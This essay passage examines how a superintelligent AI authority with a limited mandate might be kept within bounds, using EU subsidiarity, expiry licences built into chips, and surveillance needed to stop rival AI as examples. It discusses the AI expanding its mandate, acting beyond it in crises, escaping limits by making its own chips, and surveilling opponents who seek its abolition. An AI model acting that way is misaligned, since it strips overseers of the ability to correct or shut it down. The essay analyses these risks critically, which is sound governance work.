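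The European Union lets lower levels of government object when they think it is exceeding its role. Under its principle of subsidiarity, it should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. National parliaments have eight weeks to complain that a proposed law breaks this principle. If the complaints represent at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the body that proposed the law, normally the European Commission, has to review it. But that body may then keep, amend or withdraw the proposal.

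Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to Monti II, a proposed regulation on the right to take collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal but did not accept that it had broken the principle. It said the proposal lacked support among the national governments that needed to approve it. When parliaments reached the threshold again in 2013 and 2016, the Commission kept its proposals.

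The parliaments were not neutral judges either. Rost cites research by Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, who found that most of the objections to Monti II concerned the policy, not whether the EU was the right body to make it. People who dislike a decision often say that the ruler had no right to make it. The warning drew attention to the dispute, but the Commission gave way because it needed the governments' votes. A singleton that did not need such votes could have the same procedure and ignore every warning.

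A mandate can also grow without anyone breaking the rules. Rost describes three ways this could happen to a superintelligent authority with a limited task. Legislatures impressed by its work might vote to give it more tasks. In a crisis, it might act beyond its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it succeeded. And because problems overlap, it could always find a connection between its task and another. An authority that prevents pandemics could have good reasons to regulate hospitals, then the farms where diseases pass from animals to people, and then travel.

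Rost suggests a remedy for each. A constitution could make new grants of power difficult, governments could write emergency procedures in advance, and an independent body could settle disputes about boundaries. These would be worth having. People may reasonably choose to give a successful authority more work, but they should make sure they can take it back. An independent body would help with that only if the authority could not overrule it.

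### Limits built into the ruler

Designers of an AI could try to make a ruler that does not want to exceed its mandate, which the drafters of a constitution cannot do. Goertzel argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not apply to a machine. If an AI's design inclines it to pursue certain goals, he sees no reason why it should replace them with selfish ones. This is a good answer to the assumption that every ruler will inevitably seek more power. But an AI could overstep its limits without any ambition, by misunderstanding its task or applying its instructions too literally.

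Rost asks what could make a superintelligence keep to a mandate whose limits it could overcome. It might value the limits, but giving it that value is part of the alignment problem. Its design might make escape impossible however capable it became, but nobody has shown how to do this. It might not be capable enough to escape, but then it would not be the kind of ruler he is discussing. He also leaves open that it might decide through its own reasoning to accept limits, because people's trust would help it govern. A singleton that did not need their cooperation would have less reason to care about their trust.

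Goertzel believes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it repeatedly redesigns itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they think a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. Goertzel has a point, since a machine that hardly changes has fewer chances to lose its goals. But a Nanny would need the right goals from the start, and people would find it very hard to correct a machine that surpassed them as much as they surpass apes.

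Listed powers, expiry dates and built-in limits each depend on something different.

| Device | What it needs in order to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Listed powers | A judge whose rulings the ruler cannot ignore | The ruler decides what the list covers, as the Security Council does under Article 39 |
| Expiry date | A ruler who still needs other people when the date comes, and a rule that does not reward delay | The ruler stays, as Caesar did, or the date never arrives, as with the UN review |
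| Built-in limits | The right goals at the launch, and a design that the AI cannot or will not change | The limits contain a mistake that nobody can correct |

Combining the devices would help. For example, engineers could build an expiry date into an AI's chips, so that the chips stopped working unless several governments renewed a licence every year. The governments could let the licence expire without persuading the AI to leave or understanding everything it had done. But the licence would be useless once the AI could make its own chips, and a ruler that controlled robot factories, like Goertzel's Nanny, could probably do that. A device like this is therefore much better suited to an AI that is not yet supreme.

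### When the task requires watching everyone

A narrow task can still require enormous powers. Suppose a singleton is allowed only to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, and that building one takes 100,000 specialised chips at first. Inspectors could watch the few places that have that many and leave everyone else alone.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. If that continued, the same system would need about 410 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten, a roughly 59,000-fold reduction. To carry out the same mandate, the singleton would then have to monitor nearly every computer in the world, or stop people from discovering better algorithms, which would mean policing mathematics and private conversations.

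Progress in algorithms might slow, especially if the singleton had closed the laboratories responsible for most of it. The singleton could also control the factories that make chips, which would be less intrusive than inspecting every home. So the task might not require total surveillance, but nobody writing the mandate could promise that it never would. Anyone who defends the authority as necessary should at least insist that it use the least intrusive method that works and publish its reasons before moving to a more intrusive one.

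AI could make surveillance less harmful. It could check everyone's computers for forbidden AI training, immediately delete any other data it collected, and never show a person's messages to another human being. Most people would probably prefer this to having police officers read their messages. But only the system's instructions would keep it from looking for other things, and whoever could change those instructions could use it against critics the same day.

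Surveillance would also make the mandate harder to end, because the authority could see people organising to abolish it. It might even regard them as part of the danger, since closing it down could let someone build a rival AI. The mandate should therefore protect peaceful political opposition, including campaigns for abolition, and forbid the authority to use surveillance against it. This protection would do little if the authority itself decided which opponents were peaceful.
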